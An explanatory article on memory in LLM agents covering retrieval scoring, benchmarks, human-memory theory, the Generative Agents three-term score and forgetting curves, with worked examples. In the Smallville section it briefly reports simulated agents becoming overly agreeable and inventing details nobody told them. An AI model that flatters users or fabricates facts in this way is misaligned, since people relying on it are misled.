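# How LLM agents score and retain memories: importance, recency, interference and transfer to long-term storage

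## How an agent's external memory works

A large language model (LLM) generates text from its weights, the numbers set during training, and its prompt, the text it receives each time it is used. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps or sessions, with tools or in conversation. It encounters new facts as it works, such as a user's preferences or a changed appointment. As Fu, Qi and colleagues point out in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), most agents' weights stay fixed after deployment, so these facts are not stored in the weights.

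An agent's memories go into a memory store, a collection of records outside the model. The prompt cannot hold the whole store indefinitely because it has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer prompts also cost more and take longer to process. So when the agent needs information from its past, software copies only a few records from the store into the prompt. It selects them by retrieval score, a number used to rank the stored records for the question at hand.

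### From writing to recall

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a memory into formation (turning events into records), evolution (merging, correcting or discarding records) and retrieval. A change of meeting venue, an example Fu and colleagues use to illustrate their own system, can show all three stages. Suppose a user tells an office assistant four things over ten days in March, and the assistant saves each as an episode, a raw record of what happened. On 13 March, in a new session, the user asks, "Where is the budget meeting?"

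| Record | Text | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 March | The budget meeting is in Room 12. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| B, 10 March | We've moved the budget session to Harbour Hall. | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| C, 11 March | Parking at Harbour Hall costs four euros an hour. | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| D, 12 March | Priya is allergic to peanuts. | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The vectors, invented here for easy arithmetic, stand for embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and its training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar lists. Ranking records by the closeness of these lists is called dense retrieval. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

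cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

Here q · m is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Every vector in the example has length 1, so if the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), record A gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Real embeddings have many more entries. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use what they know about a user, compared embeddings with 1,024 to 3,072 entries.

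Lexical retrieval ranks records by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula is BM25, which *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), a study of how to choose examples for a prompt, sets out in full. With the constants renamed a and b, it reads:

BM25(q, m) = sum over the words t in q of IDF(t) × f(t, m) × (a + 1) / [f(t, m) + a × (1 − b + b × |m| / L)]

In this formula, f(t, m) counts how often the word t occurs in record m, |m| is now the record's length in words, and L is the average record length. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, so "budget" counts for more than "the". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long records because they are more likely to match words by chance. Common settings are a = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

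The two methods fail on different questions. Lysenstøen (2026), in *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*, gives the example "what did I say was wrong with my new car?" The record "The Honda's brakes keep squealing" shares no words with that question, so BM25 scores it zero, while a good embedding model places the two texts close together. The opposite happens with an order number or an unusual surname, where the exact string matters and its general meaning hardly helps.

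In the venue example, both methods rank record A first because it is closest to the question in wording and in meaning, even though it is out of date. Top-k retrieval puts only the k highest-scoring records into the prompt. With k = 1, the prompt includes only the Room 12 record, and the agent sends the user to the wrong place. With k = 2, it includes both venues and their dates, and the model has to work out that Harbour Hall replaced Room 12. A larger k adds the record about the parking fee and, eventually, the one about peanuts. The experiments in *Know It, Act on It* used k = 10.

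Scoring memories only by relevance, or similarity to the current question, thus leaves out something that matters. Many designers add a term for recency, which falls with the time since a memory was made or last used, and a term for importance, which rates how much the memory matters regardless of the current question. Others change the records themselves through consolidation, which rewrites raw episodes into summaries, facts or rules for lasting use. Consolidation could turn A and B into the single entry "budget meeting: Harbour Hall". With that entry, the agent can answer the question at any k, but it can't answer "where was the meeting going to be at first?" Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, criticise several memory systems for overwriting old values in this way.

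Dense retrieval also has a mathematical limit that changing k does not remove. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) shows that for any fixed embedding length, there are collections in which certain combinations of documents can never be the top k results for any query. The proof covers systems that use one vector per text, and it does not predict which combinations will fail.

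### Two tests of recall

Researchers mostly measure agent memory on two benchmarks. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, built LoCoMo from conversations between pairs of LLM agents. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens and span up to 32 sessions. LoCoMo's 1,986 questions cover single facts, facts scattered across sessions, times and general knowledge, and include a group of trick questions. The usual evaluation, which *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) follows, leaves out the trick questions and scores the remaining 1,540.

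*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions, with the evidence for each hidden in a long history of chats between a user and an assistant. The history is about 115,000 tokens in the short version (LongMemEval-S) and 1.5 million in the long one. The questions test whether a system can extract a fact, combine facts from several sessions, reason about time, keep track of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer.

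On LoCoMo, Lysenstøen measured how often a retrieval method ranked a session containing the answer first. BM25 did so for 64.0% of questions. Dense retrieval did so for 42.7% when it averaged all the turns of a session into one vector, and for 66.4% when it compared the question with each turn and kept the best match. Averaging evidently obscures a single relevant remark among dozens. A weighted sum of BM25 and the best-match score reached 75.2%. On a hard subset of LongMemEval-S, with a smaller embedding model, the same combination barely improved on BM25 (59.4% against 58.9%), which Lysenstøen attributes to the heavy overlap in wording between questions and answers there.

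Retrieving from memory is worthwhile only if it works better than giving the model the full history. Fu and colleagues compared the two on LoCoMo, where the whole conversation fits easily into the prompt. GPT-6 Luna answered 84.22% of the questions correctly with the full history and 88.96% with their own memory system, in which the agent keeps its notes as linked documents. Five of the other six memory systems they tested did worse than the full history, and the weakest, MemoryOS, scored 56.23%.

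Top scores on both benchmarks are now high. Zhu and Wu report 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo for a system that combines lexical and dense search. However, Penfield Labs, in *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, so a system that answered every question truthfully would score about 93.6% under a strict judge. In practice, the language model that marks the answers accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong ones. Differences of a point or two near the top therefore mean little, but errors in the answer key can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 56% and 84%. Answering questions about a conversation is also easier than acting on what it contained. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo fell to between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the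 agent learned in earlier ones.

### What psychology lends to the design

Much of the vocabulary of agent memory comes from the study of human memory. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed that people have a sensory register (which holds raw impressions for an instant), a short-term store and a long-term store. In their model, as summarised in *Human-inspired Perspectives* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024), information in the short-term store vanishes within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it, and some of it passes into the long-term store, where it is relatively permanent. Agent designers adopted the short-term and long-term stores, as a small buffer of recent records and a lasting store, and inherited the problem of deciding what should pass from one to the other. Hu and colleagues argue that one container can serve both purposes, and that the difference lies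 in when the agent writes to it and reads from it.

Psychologists have explained forgetting in two main ways. In the decay account, a memory weakens with time, an idea that reached agent design through the forgetting curve and the activation equation of ACT-R, a computer model of cognition. In the interference account, the memory survives, but the person fails to find it because related memories compete with it. Shiffrin and Atkinson took the second view in *Storage and Retrieval Processes in Long-Term Memory*, treating the long-term store as permanent and attributing forgetting to a search that becomes less efficient as new information arrives. A database fits this description fairly well. A record stays unchanged unless someone programs its deletion, and the agent "forgets" it only when retrieval fails to return it.

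In the classic interference experiment, people learn pairs of words and then learn new pairs that keep the first word and change the second. Interference is called proactive when the old partner gets in the way of the new one, and retroactive when the new partner gets in the way of the old one. Room 12 obstructing Harbour Hall is proactive interference. It would have been retroactive if the user had asked for the original venue and been told Harbour Hall. John McGeoch explained both kinds in 1932 by competition between responses, and later theorists added that new learning partly erases the old. Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, reproduced the main findings using only competition and gradual changes of context, without any erasure. Their account is therefore easier to apply to stored text, which new entries leave intact.

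A related idea is cue overload, in which a cue becomes less reliable at retrieving any particular memory as more memories are linked to it. For example, "budget meeting" works well as a cue when the store contains one such meeting, but poorly when it contains sixty.

An agent's external memory resembles human memory in function. People and agents both hold more than they can use at once and need a cue to select from it, but nothing in a vector database works like a nerve cell. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) liken a model's weights to the neocortex and its external store to the hippocampus, and they present this openly as an analogy. Models' behaviour also matches people's only in part. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models lists of facts in the prompt and then tested their recognition. As more facts involved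 the same person or place, the models more often accepted false combinations, an interference effect also seen in people. But the models did not show the human advantage for the first and last items on a list, at least at the lengths tested.

### Competition as a ratio

Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981), in *Search of Associative Memory*, gave competition between memories an exact form. In their theory, known as SAM, the chance that a memory comes up depends on how strongly it answers to the cues compared with everything else that answers to them. In simplified form:

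P(i) = strength(i) × similarity(i) / sum over all memories j of [strength(j) × similarity(j)]

Strength is how firmly a memory is held, and similarity is how closely it matches the cue. If a target has strength 0.9 and similarity 0.8, their product is 0.72. A competitor with strength 0.6 and similarity 0.7 has a product of 0.42. The target's share is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.42), or 63%. With four such competitors, its share falls to 0.72 / (0.72 + 4 × 0.42), or 30%, even though its own strength and similarity haven't changed.

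Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's original model multiplies the strengths of association between a memory and each cue, such as the general context or a particular word. Those strengths grow with the time an item spends in a four-word short-term buffer. The model's ratio gives only the chance of *sampling* a memory in one draw. Recovering the sampled memory's content then succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−S), where S is the sum of the strengths linking the cues to the memory. In their simulations, the search repeats until about 30 attempts have failed. Repeated draws make competition matter considerably less, since a memory with a 30% share has a 66% chance of being sampled at least once in three independent draws.

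The usual agent score has no such denominator. Software scores each record on its own similarity, age and importance, then sorts the list. (Scores can still depend slightly on other records. For example, the rarity weights in BM25 shift as the store grows.) A target that scores 0.72 ranks first whether it has one competitor at 0.42 or four hundred. Competitors can push it out of the top k only by scoring higher. If k = 10 and nine near-duplicates score 0.73, the target comes tenth and still enters the prompt. A tenth duplicate with the same score would exclude it, whereas under the ratio rule that duplicate would lower the target's share from 10% to 9%.

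Competing memories can also cause errors after retrieval, when the model reads them. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes answer with an old value even when the current one is in the same prompt. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites work in which failure to use the evidence was a bigger obstacle than failure to retrieve it. So with k = 2, the assistant may still say Room 12 even though it has the information it needs to send its user to Harbour Hall.

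## Generative Agents: adding recency, importance and relevance

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the common practice of ranking memories by a sum of recency, importance and relevance. The paper describes Smallville, a game world in which GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the actions and speech of 25 characters. Each character needed access to its own past to behave believably for days at a time. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent-memory systems, reports that most retrieval-based systems still use the *Generative Agents* score.

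A Smallville agent keeps its memories in a memory stream, a list of records in plain English, each marked with when it was created and last retrieved. The first records come from a one-paragraph biography, which the software splits into separate facts. The agent then adds what it observes ("The refrigerator is empty") and what it plans to do. The list soon became too long to fit in the prompt, and summarising all of it gave poor results. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella, a character who works in a café, what she was passionate about, the agent working from a summary gave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness. When given a few well-chosen records instead, it mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

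### The three terms

Generative Agents computes a memory's recency as 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved. Retrieving a memory therefore resets its recency to 1.

Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. Each time the agent saves a memory, the software prompts the model to rate the memory's "poignancy", giving brushing teeth as an example of 1 and a break-up as an example of 10. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. The rating is a guess, because nobody knows when a memory is saved what the agent will later need to recall. As *MEMOIR* (2026) points out, the rating then stays fixed, whereas some later systems revise it according to whether the memory helped.

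Relevance is the cosine between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the present situation.

The three numbers have different ranges, so Park and colleagues apply min-max scaling, which brings each of them to between 0 and 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest and highest values are those found among all the memories under comparison. The retrieval score is then:

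score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. They put as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as would fit, so the number of memories retrieved, k, was not fixed.

Three invented memories show how the formula works. Each cell gives the raw value and then the scaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance |
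|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 |
| B | 24 | 0.887 → 0.64 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.17 |
| C | 72 | 0.697 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 1.00 |

With equal weights, A scores 1.00, B scores 1.80 and C scores 1.50, so B, yesterday's dramatic event, ranks above C, the memory that best matches the situation. With weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance, A scores 0.50, B scores 2.82 and C scores 4.00, so C ranks first. Equal weights may suit a character in a simulated town, who might keep thinking about a break-up, but they suit a helpdesk less well.

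### What scaling does to the score

A decay factor of 0.995 per hour is slow. Raw recency takes ln 2 / −ln 0.995, or about 138 hours, to halve. That is nearly six days, and Park and colleagues ran Smallville for two. A memory that an agent had not retrieved over those two days would still have a raw recency of 0.79.

Scaling largely offsets this slow decay. Suppose the agent last retrieved one candidate an hour ago, another two hours ago, and all the others in between. The raw recency values range only from 0.990 to 0.995, but the scaled values range from 0 to 1. A one-hour difference then counts for as much as the full difference in importance between the least and most important memories in the store.

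A single old record has the opposite effect. Add a memory D to the example, 1,000 hours old, with an importance of 2 and a similarity of 0.30. D is the worst candidate on all three measures and scores 0. But D is so old that B and C now appear almost equally recent, and their scaled recency values rise from 0.64 and 0.00 to 0.89 and 0.70. B's total rises to 2.06 and C's to 2.20, so adding D makes C overtake B. Other records can therefore change which memory scores highest by changing the minimum and maximum, even though the score has no denominator like the one in Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's ratio.

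Scaling also needs a rule for when all the values are equal, since the formula would then divide by zero. In that case, the *episodic_memory* code in Mesa-LLM, a library for simulations with language-model agents, gives every record the midpoint, 0.5. Its programmers say they mirrored a helper function in the code that Park and colleagues released.

Retrieving a memory also restarts its recency decay, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again. If the agent retrieves only B and the same situation arises an hour later, B's recency rises to 1.00 while C's remains 0.00. B's lead over C grows from 0.30 to 0.67, even though B is no more useful than before.

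### The budget meeting again

The office assistant ranked records by relevance alone and sent its user to Room 12, although the meeting had moved to Harbour Hall. Adding recency and importance to the example shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose the model rates the importance of both venue records as 3, the parking fee as 2 and Priya's peanut allergy as 8, and each record's age is a whole number of days.

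| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.5, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 12 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 3.33 |
| Harbour Hall | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.68 | 3.17 |
| Parking fee | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 1.45 | 2.29 |
| Peanut allergy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

Equal weights correctly rank Harbour Hall above Room 12, but they rank the peanut allergy first even though the question is about a meeting. The assistant therefore retrieves only the allergy at k = 1 and needs k = 2 to retrieve the correct venue as well. The second set of weights moves the allergy down to third but puts Room 12 first again.

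Other weights would get this question right, but a memory's age is a poor guide to whether someone has corrected it. A recency term lowers the scores of the Room 12 record and Priya's allergy in the same way, even though the record went out of date within a week and the allergy will still be true in a year, when its recency is close to zero.

### Reflection

Importance ratings also determine when an agent in Smallville reflects, which is Park and colleagues' form of consolidation. The software adds up the ratings of the agent's latest events, and the agent reflects when the sum passes 150. Uneventful stretches therefore delay reflection. It would take 76 events rated 2 to pass the threshold, but only 19 events rated 8. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

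To begin a reflection, the software gives the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for three high-level questions that could be answered from them, such as what topic a character is passionate about. It then uses each question as a query to retrieve memories with the three-term score. The model writes five insights from these memories and cites the records that support each one. The software saves the insights in the memory stream, with pointers to the evidence, and later retrievals rank them alongside ordinary observations for inclusion in the prompt.

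Park and colleagues illustrate the benefit of reflection with Klaus, a student who is writing a paper on gentrification. They asked the agent which acquaintance Klaus would choose to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, it picked Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because Klaus had met him most often, although the two only ever passed each other in the corridor. With reflections in the store, the agent could draw on the conclusions that Klaus was passionate about research and that Maria, another student, was putting effort into her own research, so it chose Maria. Frequent events dominate a list of raw episodes, and reflection let the agent recall what those episodes had in common.

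Reflections can also cite earlier reflections, forming a tree with observations at the bottom. A mistaken conclusion can then become evidence for the next one, and repeated rewriting adds other risks. But the observations stay in the stream, and a person can use the pointers to trace a conclusion back to them.

### How well the agents remembered

After two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories and plans, their likely reactions to events and their views of other characters. They collected five sets of answers. One came from the full system, three came from ablations (versions with parts removed), and one came from crowdworkers who watched a replay of a character's life and answered in its role. A hundred other people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method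 similar to chess ratings.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except that between the crowdworkers and the agents without a memory stream. Park and colleagues also report that the full system beat the version without memory by about eight standard deviations. This figure isn't comparable with an ordinary effect size, because the standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in.

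The ablations removed whole kinds of memory, and none dropped the recency term, ranked memories by relevance alone or tried other weights. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that access to observations, plans and reflections made the agents more believable, but no evidence on whether the three-term score was a good way to choose among memories. Believability is also a looser standard than accuracy, although the judges could look up everything in the agent's memory stream.

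Park and colleagues also tracked how two pieces of news spread through the town. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party. Two days later, eight of the 25 agents knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. The researchers found the conversation in which each agent had learned the news, so none of them had made it up. Of the 12 agents who received Isabella's invitation, five came. Three others said they had conflicting plans. The remaining four said they were interested when asked, but had made no plan to go.

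The agents sometimes failed to retrieve memories they needed. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when the researchers asked him about the election, he replied that he hadn't been following it closely. Tom wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The software had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory of hearing about the party. The score ranks each memory separately, so a memory doesn't rank higher when another memory makes sense only alongside it.

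Other errors arose after retrieval, so better scoring would not have prevented them. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running for office, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the eighteenth-century economist that came from the model's training.

The agents' behavior showed signs of drift even within two days. As they learned about more places, some started having lunch at the bar, which the designers had meant for the evening. Other characters kept proposing ideas for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be helpful made the characters too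 agreeable. The memory stream probably prolonged the effect because it recorded every suggestion.

### Which weights people use

The weights matter, as the examples show, but designers have had little evidence for choosing them. Park and colleagues use equal weights in their paper. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that the released code does too, but this is a second-hand account, so anyone who wants to reproduce Smallville should check the code itself. Park (2024) presented the formula without values for the weights in a Stanford lecture, *Architecting Generative Agents*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise in which students keep all the weights at 1 and add a fourth term for emotional charge, with a bonus of half for unpleasant memories.

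Programmers who copied the design changed it considerably. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory*, a ready-made version in a popular programming library, has a default importance weight of 0.15, which a comment in the source code says makes importance count for less relative to the other terms. It divides the 1–10 rating by 10 and multiplies the result by the weight, so even a break-up adds at most 0.15 to a memory's score. With that weight, and the others left at 1, memory B drops from first place to last, with 0.95 against 1.00 for A and 1.08 for C.

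Small details of code can matter as much as the weights. An early version of LangChain's software reads only the first character of the model's reply, so a rating of 10 counts as 1 and the most important memories get the lowest score. LangChain also leaves reflection off unless the programmer sets a threshold, which it compares with the sum of the reduced scores. The equivalent of Park and colleagues' threshold of 150 is therefore 2.25, and with a threshold of 150 it would take at least a thousand memories to trigger one reflection. Mesa-LLM departs further from the original. Its retrieval adds importance and recency but has no relevance term yet, so the agent's current question doesn't affect which memories it gets.

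What counts as important also depends on the agent's task. "Poignancy" suits characters who have crushes and break-ups, but an agent may also need to remember that a budget meeting has moved, which is not poignant. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) replaces hand-set weights with learned ones and uses the resulting value to decide what to store, retrieve and forget. On LongMemEval, the learned weights favoured reliable facts that users had stated about themselves. The paper suggests that usefulness for the task might matter more for a coding agent.

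### A trial in coding agents

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tested an adapted version of the score on software-repair agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents received descriptions of real bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, and had at most 25 steps to work on each. Results accumulated as the agents read files and ran tests, and because tokens were capped, the score determined which results stayed in the prompt. It weighted recency at 0.5, importance at 2 and relevance at 3, and measured time in steps instead of hours. The model rated how relevant each record would be to the remaining work.

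The researchers compared six ways of managing the prompt. One kept the full history with no cap, and the other five shared the same cap for each task. Of those five, two used a simple rule to drop either the oldest records or the least recently used ones. Two more shortened records, using either one general rule or rules for each type of record. The last used the three-term score. The main measure was the number of repeated calls, in which the agent used a tool in exactly the same way as before. Repeated calls may be a sign that the agent has lost track of an earlier result.

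Only eight of the 24 tasks finished in all six arms. Thirteen stopped because even the shortest prompt the procedure could build exceeded the cap, and three stopped because one of the shortening methods had nothing left to shorten.

| Arm | Repeated calls per task | Extra model calls, all eight tasks | Median time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no cap | 0.000 | 0 | 131.7 |
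| Drop the oldest | 1.125 | 0 | 103.0 |
| Drop the longest unused | 0.875 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Three-term score | 0.750 | 285 | 143.9 |
| Shorten by one rule | 0.625 | 0 | 102.0 |
| Shorten by type of record | 0.250 | 169 | 154.4 |

The arm that used the three-term score did not differ significantly from any of the other four capped arms. Its agents made 0.375 fewer repeated calls per task than those in the arm that dropped the oldest records, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 fewer to 0.375 more. The agents made 198 model calls to do the tasks, and the software made another 285 to rate importance. All eight tasks took longer than they did in the arm that dropped the oldest records, by 67 seconds on average, though part of that difference came from the agents making different choices.

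The trial could hardly have detected a benefit from the score, so it does not show that the score is useless. Compared with the drop-the-oldest rule, the score led to fewer repeated calls on three tasks, more on two and the same number on three. The entire average difference comes from one task, where the count was 3 under one method and 0 under the other. The statistical test ignores ties, which leaves five tasks, and even if all five favoured the same method, the p-value could not fall below 0.0625. After correction for four comparisons, no result could count as significant unless all eight tasks favoured the same method in at least one comparison. Each method also ran only once per task, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results.

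The design also has a limit that a larger sample would not remove. *Measure Before You Manage* compares whole mechanisms and states that it is not an ablation of the score. The shortening methods differ from the score in how they store records and in which ones they can bring back. The eviction rules are closer, since they pack the prompt in the same way, but the amount of text that reached the model still differed by up to 30% on a task. Because no arm left out importance while keeping recency and relevance, the trial can't show whether the 285 ratings contributed anything. Repeated calls are also an imperfect measure, because running the same test again after changing the code is good practice, and the researchers had no valid check of whether the agents had fixed the bugs. The cost figures are firmer. Importance ratings add to the cost of every task, so a designer who uses them needs evidence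 of a benefit.

### When combining terms helps

An experiment that does vary single terms comes from Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTRENDER*. Their system also chooses which earlier tool results an agent sees, here within a limit of 6,000 tokens of history. It has no importance rating. Its third term is observed reuse, which measures how often the agent's later steps have repeated distinctive strings, such as an account number, that first appeared in a given result:

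usefulness = e^(−0.3 × age in turns) + (1 − e^(−0.2 × reuse)) + relevance

The three terms have equal weights. Each repetition of a string counts only towards the first result that contained it, and it counts for less if other results contain the string too. Kashmira and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to split a dinner bill among roommates. At turn 8 it looks up the roommates' contact details. It uses two of the email addresses at turns 15 and 16, and at turn 18 it needs the third. By then the contact list is ten turns old, so its recency is only 0.05. The records most similar to the current step are about making payments, so selection by either recency or relevance drops the list. But the agent has just used another address from the list, which raises the list's reuse score and helps keep the whole list in the prompt.

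Kashmira and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on two tests to separate the effects of the terms. One was AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and in the other the agent searches for the answers to eight questions at once. They also measured how often each rule would have had a result in the prompt when the agent reused it.

| Terms in the score | AppWorld tasks completed (%) | Question-answering score (%) | Reused results kept, AppWorld (%) | Same, for results over 25 turns old (%) |
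|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 71.4 | 48.5 | 63.8 | 18.5 |
| Relevance | 73.2 | 47.5 | 71.4 | 47.1 |
| Recency and relevance | 72.6 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 22.7 |
| Recency, relevance and reuse | 75.6 | 53.1 | 87.2 | 68.5 |

Adding recency to relevance improved question answering, but on AppWorld the combination kept fewer of the reused results than either term alone. Of the oldest results, it kept less than half as many as relevance alone. A term that helps with one kind of task can therefore displace results that another kind needs. Recency decays much faster here than in Smallville, with a half-life of just over two turns, so a slower decay might have done less harm.

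Adding reuse improved every figure in the table. Part of the improvement in retention follows from the definitions, since Kashmira and colleagues use repeated strings both to compute the reuse term and to decide which results the agent needed. Task completion is an independent check, and it rose by three percentage points over recency and relevance together, or five of AppWorld's 168 tasks.

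## Memories that fade with time and strengthen with use

In Smallville, a memory fades at the same rate however often the agent has retrieved it. People tend to forget more slowly what they have gone over several times. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a language-model agent a memory with this property. They built it for SiliconFriend, a chatbot companion, and took the idea from the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people lose what they have learned. In MemoryBank, the curve is an exponential:

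R = exp(−t / S)

R is retention, t is the time since the memory was made or last recalled, and S is its strength. S starts at 1 when something first comes up in conversation. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, which restores retention to 100% and slows the next decline. If t is measured in days, a memory at S = 1 drops to exp(−3), or about 5%, after three days without a recall. A memory already recalled twice has S = 3 and drops only to exp(−1), or about 37%, in the same time. Retention halves in about 17 hours at S = 1 and in just over two days at S = 3.

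MemoryBank uses retention to decide which memories stay in the store and ranks them by dense retrieval alone. Zhong and colleagues set no cut-off below which a memory disappears. They write that a recalled item is forgotten "with a lower probability", which suggests treating R as a chance of survival. They also do not specify the unit of t, which greatly affects the result. On 13 March, when the user asks about the budget meeting, the Room 12 record is ten days old and the Harbour Hall record is three days old. If t is in days, their retention is 0.005% and 5%, so the assistant has probably lost both the outdated venue and the correct one. If t is in weeks, the figures are 24% and 65%.

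Zhong and colleagues call their model exploratory and highly simplified. They included forgetting to make a companion seem more natural, not to improve accuracy. Later designers added detail to the same curve. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) makes strength grow with the logarithm of the number of accesses, so the tenth recall adds much less than the first. Strength also depends on importance, emotional charge and how often the user has confirmed the memory. The system then sorts memories by retention into five bands, from active (above 0.8) to forgotten (0.05 or below). A memory with strength S = 1 would reach the lowest band after three units of time.

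### The slower curve of ACT-R

ACT-R, the computer model of cognition, also makes memories stronger with use and weaker with time, but it uses a power law. As *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025) explains, the base-level activation of a memory depends on how long ago each of its past uses took place:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, and d is the decay rate, often set to 0.5. Each use leaves a trace, and the traces add up. A trace loses a fixed fraction of its strength each time its age doubles, about 29% when d = 0.5. With exponential decay, it would instead lose a fixed fraction in every equal stretch of time, so a two-month-old memory would fade at the same proportional rate as one from this morning.

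To see the difference, suppose the office assistant learns about Priya's peanut allergy and recalls it on each of the next ten days while planning the catering for a conference. Nobody mentions food again for two months. The user mentions the parking fee once, two days before those two months end. The allergy then has 11 uses, so S = 11 in MemoryBank.

| Memory | Retention, MemoryBank | Activation, ACT-R |
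|---|---|---|
| Parking fee, 2 days after its only mention | 13.5% | −0.35 |
| Allergy, 60 days after the last recall | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| Allergy, 120 days after the last recall | 0.002% | −0.02 |

MemoryBank's exponential scores the parking fee more than 30 times higher than the allergy. ACT-R scores the allergy higher, and would still do so after another two months without use. ACT-R's ranking fits the theory behind it, as Cao and colleagues describe it, that memory is adapted to predicting which information a person will need. Something a person has needed 11 times is fairly likely to be needed again, even after a long gap.

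ACT-R can also account for how uses are spaced. People remember more from practice spread over weeks than from the same amount of practice in an afternoon, but MemoryBank adds 1 to S however the uses are spaced. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) describes a version of the theory in which each use has its own decay rate, and the rate is higher if the memory was already very active at the time, so the traces left by cramming fade quickly.

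Computing the full sum requires a record of every past use. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) replaces it with an approximation that needs only a count n and the time since the last use:

B ≈ ln(n + 1) − d × ln(t + 1)

With n = 10, t = 60 and d = 0.5, this gives the allergy 0.34, close to the 0.31 from the full sum. The published version adds a term for salience. The 1 added inside the second logarithm also prevents activation from becoming infinite at the moment of use, as happens in ACT-R's formula.

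### Memory Bear

Wen and Sun (2025), in *Memory Bear AI*, a company report on a commercial memory system, combine the two curves. They put ACT-R's sum in the place where MemoryBank has S:

R = floor + (1 − floor) × exp(−λ × t / (t₁^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)))

In this formula, t is the time since the latest retrieval, λ sets the overall speed of forgetting, and the floor is the part of the activation that never fades. When a memory's activation falls below a threshold, the software marks it as pending and may then hide it, weaken its links to other memories or compress it.

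The combination has a side effect that Wen and Sun do not discuss. The ages in the sum keep growing, so the sum shrinks while t rises. For a memory used once, the exponent is −λ × t^(1+d), so retention falls more and more steeply compared with a plain exponential until it reaches the floor. In the catering example, t divided by the sum is 43.9 for the allergy and 2.8 for the parking fee. The parking fee therefore has the higher retention at any value of λ, which reverses ACT-R's order even though the formula contains ACT-R's sum.

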